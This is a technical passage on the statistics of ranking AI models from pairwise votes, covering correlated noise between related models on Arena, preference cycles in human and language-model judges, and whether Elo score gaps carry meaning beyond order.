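In the 2024 data, votes were more decisive between more closely related models, as expected under Thurstone's model with correlated noise. The 95% intervals for the multipliers were 1.20 to 1.76 for versions, 1.14 to 1.34 for sizes and 1.01 to 1.19 for models that share only a lab. If unrelated models have uncorrelated noise, the multipliers correspond to correlations of roughly 0.47, 0.37 and 0.20.

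A simpler check gave similar results without fitting any scores. For each pair, the researchers compared the log-odds in direct votes with the log-odds implied by results against shared opponents. Under the product rule, the slope between the two should be 1. It was 0.99 for unrelated pairs, 1.28 for versions, 1.23 for sizes and 1.10 for pairs from the same lab.

The size of the effect depends on how one handles ties. The table's figures exclude them, although voters called a tie in 44% of battles between versions and 35% of those between unrelated models. When the researchers counted ties as half wins, as Arena does, the multipliers fell to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06. Davidson's model, which has separate settings for ties, gave 1.21, 1.23 and 1.13. All six multipliers are above 1, but the estimate for versions is the least certain.

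The timing of the votes might also have mattered, because Arena often shows new models and pairs them with their predecessors. Bakshi and colleagues therefore gave each model a separate score for each week, which barely changed the multipliers. They also checked unrelated models launched within two weeks of each other and found a multiplier of 0.99.

The 2025 evidence, from 135,634 votes on 53 newer models, is weaker. The three multipliers together are unlikely to be due to chance ($p = 0.004$), but they no longer follow the order of relatedness. With the 2024 test's minimum of 50 votes per pair, the interval for versions ran from 0.97 to 2.37, so those votes alone are compatible with the 2024 results, a smaller effect, or no effect.

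Related models also write alike. In the 2025 data, similar wording predicted decisiveness so well that the family tags added almost nothing, though they still helped in the 2024 data. In both datasets, similar wording or formatting was a better predictor than similar meaning. This correlation fits the idea that voters notice small differences more easily when the answers otherwise look the same, but does not prove it.

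### The order barely changes

Correcting the scores for these effects makes almost no difference to the leaderboard. On the 2024 votes, models moved by 2.2 Elo points on average and by at most 8. No two siblings swapped places. About 89% of votes were between unrelated models, so those votes largely determine the scores, and they follow the product rule well.

The predictions for individual pairs are less accurate. When the researchers held back a fifth of the votes and predicted them from the rest, ordinary scores put the log-odds between related models about 9% too close to even. The 9% figure covers all related pairs, most of which share only a lab. At the score gaps typical of siblings, an error of this size changes the predicted win rate by about one percentage point. Someone choosing among dozens of models can ignore that, but it may matter to a lab whose new version is only slightly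 better than the old one.

Applying the published multipliers to a lab's own models may not fix the problem. Bakshi and colleagues tested this approach by learning the corrections from older votes and applying them to later releases. The family multipliers overcorrected, and the test did not establish that the predicted odds improved.

### Adding a third answer

To test Luce's axiom itself, the researchers needed choices among three answers. They had eight inexpensive models answer 200 Arena prompts, and had four language models from different labs judge the answers: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-4.1 nano, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The judges made 138,400 choices in all.

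Suppose a judge chooses among Llama 3.1 70B, the closely related Llama 3.3 70B, and model X from another lab. In a second test, an unrelated model of about the same strength replaces Llama 3.3. Under Luce's axiom, the odds of the judge choosing X over Llama 3.1 should be the same in both tests. But if Llama 3.3 draws votes mainly from Llama 3.1, as the second bus draws riders mainly from the first, those odds should be higher when Llama 3.3 is included.

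When the researchers pooled the prompts, the odds were higher for all four judges, by about 10% on average (95% interval roughly 5% to 17%). This is evidence against Luce's axiom, but the effect is far smaller than in the bus story, and it comes from language models rather than people.

When the researchers compared choices within each prompt, the shift mostly disappeared, falling to about 3% with an interval that included zero. It remained clear for GPT-4.1 nano and DeepSeek V3.2, however.

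### Similar answers, or different prompts and voters?

The drop within prompts points to another way the product rule can fail. Suppose an older and a newer model from one lab both beat another lab's model in nearly every vote on coding prompts and lose to it in nearly every vote on writing prompts. If half of the prompts are of each kind, each of the two wins half of its votes against the other lab's model, and the product rule implies that the two are evenly matched. Yet the newer model might beat the older one in 60% of votes on both kinds of prompt.

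In this example, the product rule fails because Arena pools prompts on which both siblings are strong with prompts on which both are weak, not because judges find near-copies easier to tell apart. Pooling voters would have the same effect if half of them loved the siblings' shared style and half hated it. Pooling can also reproduce the red bus pattern, in which the outsider keeps its half of the votes when all three answers are offered at once and the siblings split the rest.

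Bakshi and colleagues can't fully separate these explanations. In the experiment with language-model judges, siblings tended to do well on the same prompts. The correlation between two models' win shares across prompts was 0.35 for versions and 0.09 for unrelated models. But when the researchers sorted the prompts in the 2025 Arena data into 20 topics and gave each model a separate score for every topic, the multipliers rose slightly. That counts against a simple split between code and prose, but prompts within a topic can still be very different. A finer check isn't possible because each Arena prompt normally receives only one vote.

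The researchers also looked at human ratings in PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people rated up to four answers on one screen. After adjusting for each model's average, the ratings of two versions of the same model had a correlation of 0.50, compared with 0.14 for unrelated models. Correlated noise would produce this pattern, though shared tastes among the raters could contribute. When the researchers looked at which answer each person rated highest, they found a clear red-bus effect for only one pair, Claude 2.0 and 2.1.

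The cause matters most for training. Developers use the Bradley-Terry formula to train reward models, which learn from raters' choices to score individual answers. A reward model scores each answer given its prompt, so a problem caused by pooling prompts need not affect it. But if raters judge similar answers more decisively, the reward model could misjudge the gap between two answers from the same AI system. A test on human preferences between summaries was inconclusive. Votes between two summaries from the same system gave a multiplier of 1.17, but the estimate fell to 1.02 when only the training portion of the data was used.

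### What votes on pairs can't reveal

More votes of the same kind won't fully solve this problem. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning Correlated Reward Models* that, for three or more options, infinitely many combinations of averages and correlations in a Thurstone model produce the same win rates for every pair. In the simplest case, all the options have equal averages, and every pair splits 50–50 whatever the correlations are.

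They also prove that votes for the best of three answers are enough to recover the averages and correlations, apart from an arbitrary zero point and unit. For example, if three answers are equally good and their noise is independent, each wins a third of the votes. If two are near-copies, they get about a quarter each and the third gets half. Arena could therefore learn things from three-answer battles that it can't learn from any number of its current two-answer battles.

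Bakshi and colleagues avoid part of this limit by estimating only how decisive votes are for three kinds of related pair compared with unrelated pairs, rather than estimating every correlation. They identify related pairs using tags that come from outside the votes, but they must assume that all pairs of one kind share the same multiplier.

Xing describes a further ambiguity, which arises from judges' limited attention. Two answers may split the vote because they are about equally good, or because one has a serious fault that few judges notice. Xing writes the log-odds of a vote as

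$$\eta + \beta\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in value that a judge would find after careful thought, $\beta$ is the attention the judge pays to it, and $\eta$ is a leaning that has nothing to do with it, such as a habit of choosing the answer on the left. An even split with no such leaning could mean that $\Delta$ is zero or that $\beta$ is. If attention and leanings can vary freely from pair to pair, any set of true values can be made to fit the votes.

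Uneven attention can reverse a ranking. In an example adapted from Xing, suppose model A is truly the best, B is second and C is worst. A beats B and C in 60 of 100 votes each. C's faults are much easier to see next to B, so B beats C in 88 of 100. The majority picks the better model in every pair, but B has 128 wins and A has 120, so a Bradley-Terry fit ranks B first.

Xing also tested the product rule on 15,001 decisive Arena votes covering 74 pairs of models. The part of the log-odds that no set of scores could reproduce made up 4.2% of the total variation, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where the rule held ($p = 0.008$). Win rates can break the product rule even when no model loses to one that it indirectly beats. Xing acknowledges that the result doesn't show that attention is the cause.

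Limited attention doesn't easily explain the results for siblings. If voters struggled to see the differences between near-copies, their votes should be closer to even than the scores imply. Voters do tie siblings more often, but when they pick a winner, their votes are more lopsided than the scores imply.

### How to compare a new version with the old one

A lab that wants to know whether its new version is better than its predecessor should have judges compare the two directly. That comparison doesn't rely on the product rule, which similar answers, mixed prompts or divided voters can break. The prompts and judges should still resemble the product's actual prompts and users.

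Bakshi and colleagues ran simulations on 66 pairs of model versions and sizes. They gave the newer model in each pair a fixed number of decisive votes, either against the older one or spread over unrelated models. The table shows the typical error, in percentage points, in the newer model's estimated win rate against the older one.

| Decisive votes | Direct votes | Votes against others, ordinary scores | Votes against others, correct multiplier |
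|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.8 | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| 300 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 3,000 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 1.2 |

With ordinary scores, the error levels off at about 2.5 points however many votes the lab collects. If the lab knew the correct multiplier, the error would keep falling with more votes, but direct votes would still be more accurate. In practice, the lab wouldn't know the multiplier. The simulation assumes the 2024 estimates are correct, so the exact figures would change if the effect is smaller for current models.

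About 260 decisive votes reduce the typical error to 3 points. If 44% of battles end in a tie, collecting them takes about 460 battles. This is enough to detect a large improvement, but if the new version wins 52% of decisive votes, the lab would need about 2,400 of them to reduce the 95% margin of error to 2 points. The lab would still need votes against other companies' models to learn how the new version compares with them.

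## What happens when preferences run in circles?

Suppose voters prefer model A's answers to B's, B's to C's, and C's to A's. Any ranking of the three must contradict at least one of these results, because whichever model we put first loses to one of the others. A ranking can match every result only if preferences are transitive. Evaluators also rely on transitivity when they compare two models through a third, for example by checking which does better against a fixed baseline.

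### Weak and strong stochastic transitivity

Judges don't choose the same way every time, so researchers define transitivity in terms of win rates. Suppose A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time. *Weak stochastic transitivity* then requires A to beat C at least half the time. *Strong stochastic transitivity* requires A to beat C at least as often as the higher of the other two rates. If A beats B in 60% of votes and B beats C in 70%, the conditions work out as follows:

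| A's win rate over C | Weak | Strong | Product rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 65% | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| 72% | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| 77.8% | Holds | Holds | Holds |

Only the first row contains a cycle. In the second row, A, B, C is still the obvious order, but no model with one score per item can reproduce the win rates. The score gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C, so any curve that rises with the gap must give A a win rate of at least 70% against C. Switching from the Bradley-Terry curve to Thurstone's wouldn't fix this.

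Early Arena votes violated the stronger conditions, but with little effect on the ranking. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) lists violations among a selection of models, but GPT-4 still beat all the others. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) reports a cycle among three weak models (GPT4All, RWKV and ChatGLM) in 33,000 conversations with 20 models. Each pair of models received about 170 votes on average, including ties, so a cycle among closely matched models could easily be due to chance.

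### Where cycles come from

A judge who compares each pair only once can produce a cycle by accident. Even if her choices followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with the win rates in the last row of the table, her three choices would form a cycle about 19% of the time. If she repeated each comparison often enough and went by the majority, the cycles would disappear. Repetition helps less with a language model set to always give its most likely answer, because the model will tend to make the same arbitrary choice each time.

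Other cycles persist when the comparisons are repeated, because the judge pays attention to different features in different pairs. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky asked people to choose between gambles in which a slightly better chance of winning came with a slightly smaller prize. Some people chose the larger prize when the difference in odds was hard to notice, but the better odds when the difference was obvious. The tenant with the broken boiler could do the same with three letters, each a little longer and more thorough than the one before. She might prefer each letter to the one before because it is more thorough, but choose the first over the third because the third is far too long.

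A group's preferences can also form a cycle when every member's preferences are consistent. The French mathematician Condorcet described this problem in 1785. Suppose one voter ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Repeating the comparisons would not remove this cycle, because the voters really disagree.

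If three voters each ranked three answers at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations would give a cycle, or one in 18. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) uses this figure to show that a cycle somewhere becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. Its formula gives a chance of at least 44% with 30 answers and at least 85% with 100. These figures show that cycles can arise easily, but they don't measure how often cycles occur in practice, because real voters agree more than random ones.

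The "voters" can also be criteria. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats measures such as accuracy, running time and length of output as voters on models that took MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. In 51 of the subjects, at least one set of three measures produced a cycle. The number is high partly because there were 20 sets to try in each subject. But it shows that a single judge who prefers whichever answer wins on most criteria can also have circular preferences.

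### What Bradley-Terry does with a cycle

Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in 80 of 100 votes. Each model has 100 wins and 100 losses. A Bradley-Terry fit reproduces these totals by giving all three the same score, so it predicts a 50% win rate for every pair and is wrong by 30 percentage points each time. Three evenly matched models would get the same scores. More votes would only narrow the confidence intervals around the scores.

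When the cycle is lopsided, the scores differ, but the cycle is still visible only in the results for each pair. Suppose each pair gets 100 votes, and A beats B in 70, B beats C in 60 and C beats A in 55. A then has 115 wins in total, C has 95 and B has 90. The fit ranks them A, C, B, although most votes favored C over A and B over C.

### Counting circular triads

In 1940 the British statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed a way to measure how consistent a judge is. The judge compares every pair among $n$ items once, without ties. A set of three items that forms a cycle is a *circular triad*, and the number of them is

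$$T = \binom{n}{3} - \sum_i \binom{s_i}{2}$$

where $s_i$ is the number of items that item $i$ beat. The first term counts all possible triads. In every triad that isn't circular, exactly one item beats both of the others, and the sum counts these triads.

The *coefficient of consistency* compares $T$ with its largest possible value:

$$\zeta = 1 - \frac{T}{T_{\max}}$$

The maximum number of circular triads, $T_{\max}$, is $n(n^2-1)/24$ when $n$ is odd and $n(n^2-4)/24$ when $n$ is even. $\zeta$ is 1 for a judge with no circular triads and 0 for a judge with as many as possible. For example, suppose five answers have 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 wins. Eight of the ten triads have a clear winner, so two are circular. The maximum is five, so $\zeta = 1 - 2/5 = 0.6$.

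A cycle rate of 20% is close to random, even though 80% of triads are in order. Three comparisons have eight possible outcomes, two of which are cycles, so a judge who tosses a coin makes one triad in four circular on average. With five items, that judge would average 2.5 circular triads and a $\zeta$ of 0.5. The average $\zeta$ would be 0.75 with three items and about 0.09 with 30, so the coefficient means little without the number of items.

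### How often language models go in circles

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested two OpenAI models as judges on AlpacaEval, a set of varied instructions with answers from many models. The judges compared every pair of answers in both orders. The researchers picked sets of three models with large or small differences in ability and counted the instructions on which each judge's preferences were not transitive.

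| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Best far ahead, worst far behind | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| Best far ahead, other two close | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Top two close, worst far behind | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| All three close | 8.5% | 20.9% |

GPT-4-Turbo made more cycles when the models it compared were similar, and the same pattern appeared across all sets of three among 20 models. GPT-3.5-Turbo made cycles at close to the rate expected from coin tosses throughout. On more than 96% of instructions, at least one of its three preferences changed when the answers swapped places. GPT-4-Turbo also made cycles on instructions where the order made no difference to its choices, so position bias wasn't the only cause.

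Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased the number of cycles. Allowing ties increased both. Giving it a checklist of things to look for helped slightly. Both judges are several generations old, so newer ones may have lower rates.

When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the instructions, they found no cycles between models. The many consistent choices outweighed the few cycles on individual instructions.

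Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, argue that such averages hide trouble with particular documents. They took 30 documents from SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human marks, and had four language models compare summaries from eight systems. That gives 56 triads per document. These are the results when the judges compared the summaries for coherence:

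| Judge | Circular triads | Documents with a cycle | Worst document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.8% | 33% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.4% | 47% | 7.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 2.2% | 50% | 14.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 4.1% | 50% | 30.4% |

The share of documents with a cycle overstates the judges' inconsistency, since one circular triad in 56 is enough for a document to count. Llama never made more than two circular triads on any document, but Mistral made 17 on its worst, more than the 14 we would expect from coin tosses.

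The judges also marked each summary from 1 to 5. Gupta and Kumar used conformal prediction to turn each mark into a set of marks that should include the human one at least 90% of the time. For relevance, the sets contained about three of the five possible marks. For fluency and factual consistency, they contained nearly all five, so the judge's mark barely narrowed down the human one. Cycles were also most widespread on these two criteria. When Llama judged fluency, it produced at least one cycle on 67% of documents. Nearly all the summaries were fluent, so the judges had little difference in fluency to go on.

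### Consistent judges can still be wrong

In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) examined how much the coefficient of consistency, $\zeta$, tells us about the resulting ranking. They first simulated judges whose errors follow the Bradley-Terry model, with items evenly spaced along the scale. A higher $\zeta$ went with a ranking closer to the true order, as expected, because noise causes both the cycles and the mistakes in the simulation. A real judge can also have a bias that makes the ranking wrong without making it circular, such as always preferring the longer answer or ranking patients alphabetically.

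They then had three small open models decide who should get priority, using records of homeless people in St. Louis and of emergency patients. The models compared about 40% of the possible pairs. On all four datasets, Llama 3 8B had the highest $\zeta$, while Qwen2.5 7B's rankings changed least between two runs. Yet Qwen had the lowest $\zeta$ on three of the four. The best judge therefore depended on the measure used, and neither measure tests whether a model put the right people first.

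Pokharel and colleagues also found that the share of circular triads stayed about the same as they included more people, whereas in the simulation it fell towards zero. They conclude that the language models' errors don't follow the Bradley-Terry pattern. Their finding doesn't show this, because they drew the smaller groups at random from the larger ones, and a random subset has, on average, the same share of circular triads as the full set, whatever the judge is like. The share fell in the simulation because each added item extended the scale, so most triads contained items that were far apart and easy to order.

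### Should cycles be removed?

Some researchers treat cycles as errors. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, suspected that language models learn to make them from poor training data. They collected judgments from a large model, Qwen2.5-Max, and found the groups of answers that were caught in cycles. They put each group in order by number of wins and discarded the judgments that disagreed, about a fifth of the data. A smaller model trained on the rest had 50.5% of answers caught in cycles, compared with 64.3% for one trained on everything. (This measure counts answers rather than triads, so the 25% baseline doesn't apply.)

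However, agreement with human judges rose by only 0.6 percentage points. If cycles were the main reason the model disagreed with people, removing so many of them should have helped more. Gupta and Kumar had a similar result when they reversed the fewest judgments needed to eliminate all cycles. Compared with a ranking by number of wins, the new ranking was closer to the human ranking for one judge, further from it for another and no different for the other two. Each change was a single pair of systems swapping places.

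The opposing view is that cycles can reflect real preferences. This is clearly right about Condorcet's voters, since all three rankings are sincere and deleting votes until an order emerges would discard someone's preferences. It is less convincing for a judge whose choices change when the answers swap places. Before deciding what to do with a cycle, it therefore helps to check whether it persists when the same judge sees the pairs again in a different order, and whether it appears within individual judges' choices or only in their combined votes.

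### Round robins and models with several dimensions

A round robin, in which every model meets every other, is one alternative to a fixed baseline. Xu and colleagues used each of their 20 models as the baseline in turn, and only 20% of models kept the same place in all 20 rankings. They fitted Bradley-Terry scores to the full round robin. After a correction for answer length, the resulting ranking had a rank correlation of 0.964 with Arena's human ranking, compared with 0.950 for AlpacaEval's usual method. But a round robin of 20 models requires 190 pairings instead of 19, so some of the improvement may come from more data. It also still gives each model a single score, which averages over cycles rather than representing them.

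To represent a cycle, a model needs more than one number per answer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, give each answer a list of numbers. In the simplest version there are two, and the log-odds of A beating B are

$$a_1 b_2 - a_2 b_1$$

If we draw each answer as an arrow from the centre of a circle, this quantity is positive when B's arrow lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from A's. Three arrows of equal length, a third of a turn apart, form a cycle in which each answer beats the next by the same margin. If we fix each answer's second number at 1, the formula becomes $a_1 - b_1$, which is the Bradley-Terry model. With enough numbers per answer, the method can reproduce any set of win rates.

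Zhang and colleagues tested the method on cycles they built from answers scored separately on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. It predicted every preference correctly, while Bradley-Terry reward models got 50% to 63% right. Those models give each answer a single score, and single scores can match at most two of the three preferences in a cycle. The test therefore shows that the method can represent such cycles, but not that people's preferences contain them.

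The method also did better on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, raising the average from 74.9% to 82.3% with a small base model and from 90.6% to 91.9% with a larger one. This gain is weak evidence for cycles, because RewardBench tests whether a model picks the better of two answers, and a model that gives each answer one score could in principle get every pair right. Training chatbots with the method for three rounds raised their win rates against GPT-4-Turbo in all four set-ups. But the chatbots also wrote longer answers, and after a correction for length they did worse in all four than chatbots trained with Bradley-Terry.

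In a more direct test, Bakshi and colleagues fitted a version with four extra numbers per AI system to Arena's votes and used it to predict votes they had held back. Neither this nor the other flexible models they tried reduced the average prediction error by more than about 0.02%. On pairs of AI systems that had not been compared in the training data, these models predicted worse than Bradley-Terry, probably because they had so many adjustable numbers that they fitted some of the noise.

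Cycles may matter more for other material. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) compares several models that allow cycles. They performed about equally well on election data, but on joke ratings, a model that represents a majority vote had 32% less error than the best rival. Even the strongest cycle was mild, with each item expected to beat the next about 59% of the time.

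## Do the distances between scores mean anything, or only the order?

Doubling a lead on the Elo scale squares the odds of winning a vote. A 50-point lead gives odds of 1.33 to 1, or a win rate of 57%, and a 100-point lead gives odds of 1.78 to 1, or a win rate of 64%. Whether doubling the lead also means twice as large an improvement depends on why judges choose as they do.

### What a gap measures

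Whoever runs a ranking chooses its units. *DSArena* (2026), a ranking of AI agents for data science, has one setting for the centre of the scale and another for the lead that corresponds to 10-to-1 odds of winning. If Arena changed that lead from 400 points to 800, every gap would double, but the ratio between any two gaps would stay the same.

In Thurstone's model, a gap of 1 between two scores means that the items differ by as much as a judge's impression of that difference typically fluctuates. A large gap can therefore come from a large difference in value or from a small one that judges almost always notice.

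Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, quote an adage from psychology that "equally often noticed differences are equal", unless people notice them always or never. They point out that people always choose six cents over five, and always choose thousands of dollars over nothing. A scale based only on how often people choose each option would absurdly make these two differences equal.

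Whitfill and Slocum (2025) make the same point about AI in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. Suppose two answers differ only by an obvious spelling mistake, while in another pair one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous advice. If nearly every judge picks the better answer in both pairs, the Bradley-Terry model treats the two improvements as equally large.

Choice frequencies can still carry some information about strength of preference. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) points out that if one person's choices followed the Bradley-Terry model, enough repeated comparisons would recover her utilities, apart from an arbitrary constant. This works because, under the model, how often she makes mistakes depends only on how much is at stake, and she makes more when less is at stake. The spelling example breaks that assumption, because she makes almost no mistakes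 even though little is at stake. The argument also covers only one person, and it is much less clear what can be inferred from the frequencies when voters have different utilities.

### How to win 90% of votes with the worse model

Suppose a company is choosing between models A and B for a service that helps tenants write to their landlords. On 90% of prompts, A's letter reads a little better, which is worth 0.1 units to the user. On the other 10%, A invents a legal deadline, and the user would be 10 units better off with B's letter. The judges are experts who always pick the better letter.

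A wins 90% of the votes, so its odds are 9 to 1 and it leads by about 382 Elo points. Its average advantage is

$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 10 = -0.91$$

so users would be worse off with A. The judges made no mistakes, and more votes would only confirm the 382 points. The votes would be the same if each invented deadline cost the user 0.1 units or 1,000. In this example even the order is wrong, if we read it as an order of average benefit.

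Whitfill and Slocum prove a general version of this result. No training method that is given only which answer won on each prompt can always find the most preferred model, because it cannot weigh a gain on one prompt against a loss on another.

Levtsov and Ustalov (2025), in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, produced a similar effect by tampering with real outputs. They took texts from six systems that had rewritten passages to reverse their emotional tone, and made a second version of each system's output by adding long random strings to 5% of the texts. When systems were ranked by average edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn a text into the reference answer), five of the six tampered versions ranked below every untouched system. In the Bradley-Terry ranking, the tampered versions of Llama 2 and a system called MICE still ranked above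 three of the untouched systems.

The judge in this test was a formula that measured closeness to a reference answer, so the results are weak evidence of how people would vote. Averages are not always better either, because an average reveals rare disasters only if its scale gives them enough weight. The systems' average scores on chrF, a similarity measure that runs from 0 to 100, also barely changed.

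### Distances from gambles

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to get distances from choices without relying on mistakes. Suppose the tenant prefers an excellent letter to a decent one, and a decent one to a useless one. We offer her a decent letter for certain, or a gamble that gives her an excellent letter with probability $p$ and a useless one otherwise. We then adjust $p$ until she doesn't mind which she gets, and set

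$$u(\text{decent}) = p\,u(\text{excellent}) + (1-p)\,u(\text{useless})$$

If she is indifferent at $p = 0.8$ and we give the useless letter 0 and the excellent letter 1, the decent letter gets 0.8. The step from useless to decent is then four times as large as the step from decent to excellent. If all her choices between gambles are consistent in this way, any other utilities that fit them will differ only in their zero and unit, so the first step will still be four times as large as the second. We couldn't have learned this from her votes between pairs of letters, because she would choose the better letter every time in both pairs.

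Choosing an AI model is also a gamble, since the user doesn't know whether the model will fail on her prompt. If the units in the earlier example are von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, a consistent user would choose B. She would be indifferent between A and B if A invented deadlines on about 1% of prompts instead of 10%.

*A finitistic axiomatization of subjective probability and utility* describes a version that needs only one chance event. The experimenter first looks for an event that the person treats as a coin toss, which means that she never minds which of two prizes goes with the event and which goes with its absence. If she is then indifferent between an even chance of $x$ or $y$ and an even chance of $v$ or $w$, her utilities satisfy

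$$u(x) - u(v) = u(w) - u(y)$$

Utilities inferred from choices between gambles may reflect attitudes to risk as well as strength of preference. If someone is indifferent between $40 for certain and an even chance of $100 or nothing, these methods place her utility for $40 halfway between her utilities for nothing and $100. That could be because the first $40 matters as much to her as the next $60, or because she dislikes risk. Baccelli and Mongin (2016) discuss a school of thought, associated with the philosopher Patrick Suppes, that takes utility to represent differences in preference while still tying it to choices. On a stricter view, the utilities only summarise what she would choose.

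Davidson and Marschak proposed a way to check whether gambles and choice frequencies give the same distances. If they do, a coin toss between $a$ and $b$ lies halfway between them on both scales, so a person should choose $a$ over the toss exactly as often as she chooses the toss over $b$. Arena's votes can't provide this check because Arena never offers voters a gamble.

### Asking people what an improvement is worth

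Whitfill and Slocum tried a more direct method, asking five raters how much they would pay to get the better answer in each of more than 25,000 pairs. This took the raters roughly 6–10% longer than simply choosing. In one pair with a high value, 6.34, the worse answer to a question about data structures was just a spreadsheet error. In a pair valued at 0.13, both answers explained "nuclear family" correctly, but one was more formal and informative.

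The stated amounts were more concentrated around the middle, with fewer extreme values, than a logistic distribution. Whitfill and Slocum take this as evidence against the Bradley-Terry model. The evidence is weak because the logistic curve describes how judgments of a single pair vary, whereas their data mix thousands of pairs. They also trained one model on the amounts and another on the choices alone. The model trained on amounts predicted the amounts for new pairs with 56% less squared error, though some of its advantage may come from having learned the scale the raters used.

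The raters didn't pay these amounts, and people's willingness to pay depends on how much money they have. Whitfill and Slocum suggest adjusting for differences in wealth by dividing each rater's amounts by their standard deviation. This makes the raters more comparable, but it also hides any real difference in how much they care about good answers overall. The amounts still help distinguish a missing answer from a slightly dull one.

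### How much the curve matters

Even if we only want the distances to describe votes, they depend on the curve that links win rates to score gaps. This table shows the gap for each win rate as a multiple of the gap for a 90% win rate.

| Win rate | Logistic curve | Normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |
| 99% | 2.09 | 1.82 |
| 99.9% | 3.14 | 2.41 |

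An AI system that wins 99% of votes has more than twice the lead of one that wins 90% under the Bradley-Terry model, but less than twice under Thurstone's. The votes rarely show which statistical model is right. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) notes that the two usually give very similar fits in practice.

The choice of curve hardly matters for the leading models on Arena, because the score gap for a 55% win rate is about 2.5 times the gap for a 52% win rate under either curve. It matters much more when someone compares the gap between two neighbouring models at the top with the gap between the top and the bottom, or fits a line to ten years of scores to measure the speed of progress.

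### The case for an interval scale

The best argument that the distances mean something comes from the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, who developed a model for exams around 1960. In his model, the log-odds of a correct answer equal the student's ability minus the question's difficulty. *Paired comparisons with ties* shows that the Bradley-Terry model has the same form, with a second item in place of the question.

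Rasch wanted comparisons to be *invariant*, meaning that the difference between two students should be the same whichever questions we use to measure it. Likewise, the gap between two AI models, A and B, should be the same whichever opponent they both face. Suppose A beats C with odds of 6 to 1 and B beats C with odds of 2 to 1. Against a stronger opponent, D, A's odds are 1.5 to 1 and B's are 0.5 to 1. A's win rate is 19 percentage points higher than B's against C and 27 points higher against D, so the difference in win rates depends on the opponent. But A's odds are three times B's in both cases, which gives the same gap of 191 Elo points.

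Invariance can be tested against votes, and it can fail. Bakshi and colleagues found in tests that it held closely for unrelated models but failed for related ones, so they added a multiplier to the formula. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) explains that in Rasch's tradition, the data have to fit the model. In that tradition, a researcher should treat a poor fit as information about the items, the raters or the attribute, rather than change the formula to fit the data.

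Davidson and Marschak showed how to get distances without choosing a curve. They require only that larger differences in utility go with higher choice probabilities. Under their main test, the *quadruple condition*, if A beats B at least as often as C beats D, then A must beat C at least as often as B beats D. If this holds for every four options, and the options form a continuous range, the choice probabilities determine the utilities up to the choice of a zero and a unit.

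AI models don't form a continuous range, so their win rates determine the distances between scores less precisely. Suppose A beats B in 60% of votes, B beats C in 70%, and A beats C in 78%. Unless we assume a curve relating score differences to win rates, we learn only that B is closer to A than to C. The probabilities also have to stay strictly between 0 and 1, which raises the problem of the six cents again.

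### Michell's objection

The psychologist Joel Michell has argued since the 1990s that psychologists assume the attributes they study are quantities when they should test whether they are. Length is a quantity because lengths add up when we lay rods end to end. It isn't obvious that helpfulness is like this. One letter may be more helpful than another because it is clearer, and a third more helpful still because it cites the right law, but there may be no fact about which improvement is larger. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model produces numerical scores whether or not helpfulness is a quantity, so a gap of a given size will look like the same difference anywhere on the scale.

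Michell also pointed to a paradox in Rasch's model that applies to chatbot rankings too, which is that better judges can give a worse measurement. The distances between scores come entirely from the judges' inconsistency. If judges always chose the better of two answers, every win rate would be 0% or 100%, and only the order would be left. A defender can reply that the inconsistency follows regular laws and is therefore informative, much as the rate at which people confuse two weights is evidence of how their senses work. But this supports only a scale of how easily people tell answers apart.

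Even when votes pass the tests in the previous section, whether two gaps are equal depends on the choice of scale. Suppose three models are spaced 50 points apart. Their Bradley-Terry strengths are then in the proportions 1, 1.33 and 1.78, so the two gaps are equal in points, but the second is larger in strength. Both scales predict the same votes. The point scale is more convenient because it uses log-odds, which add up along a chain of opponents, but votes cannot establish that it is the true scale of quality.

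For unrelated models, then, it is reasonable to treat Elo points as roughly an interval scale of how decisively voters favour one model over another. Measuring usefulness on an interval scale requires evidence beyond the votes.

### No zero and no pass mark

A scale can have meaningful distances without having a true zero. In Celsius, for example, 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) describes Elo scores as a scale of this kind, on which "only differences are meaningful". A model with 1,500 points isn't 25% better than one with 1,200. There is also no score at which answers become good enough to use, since the better of two letters to a landlord may still be too poor to send.

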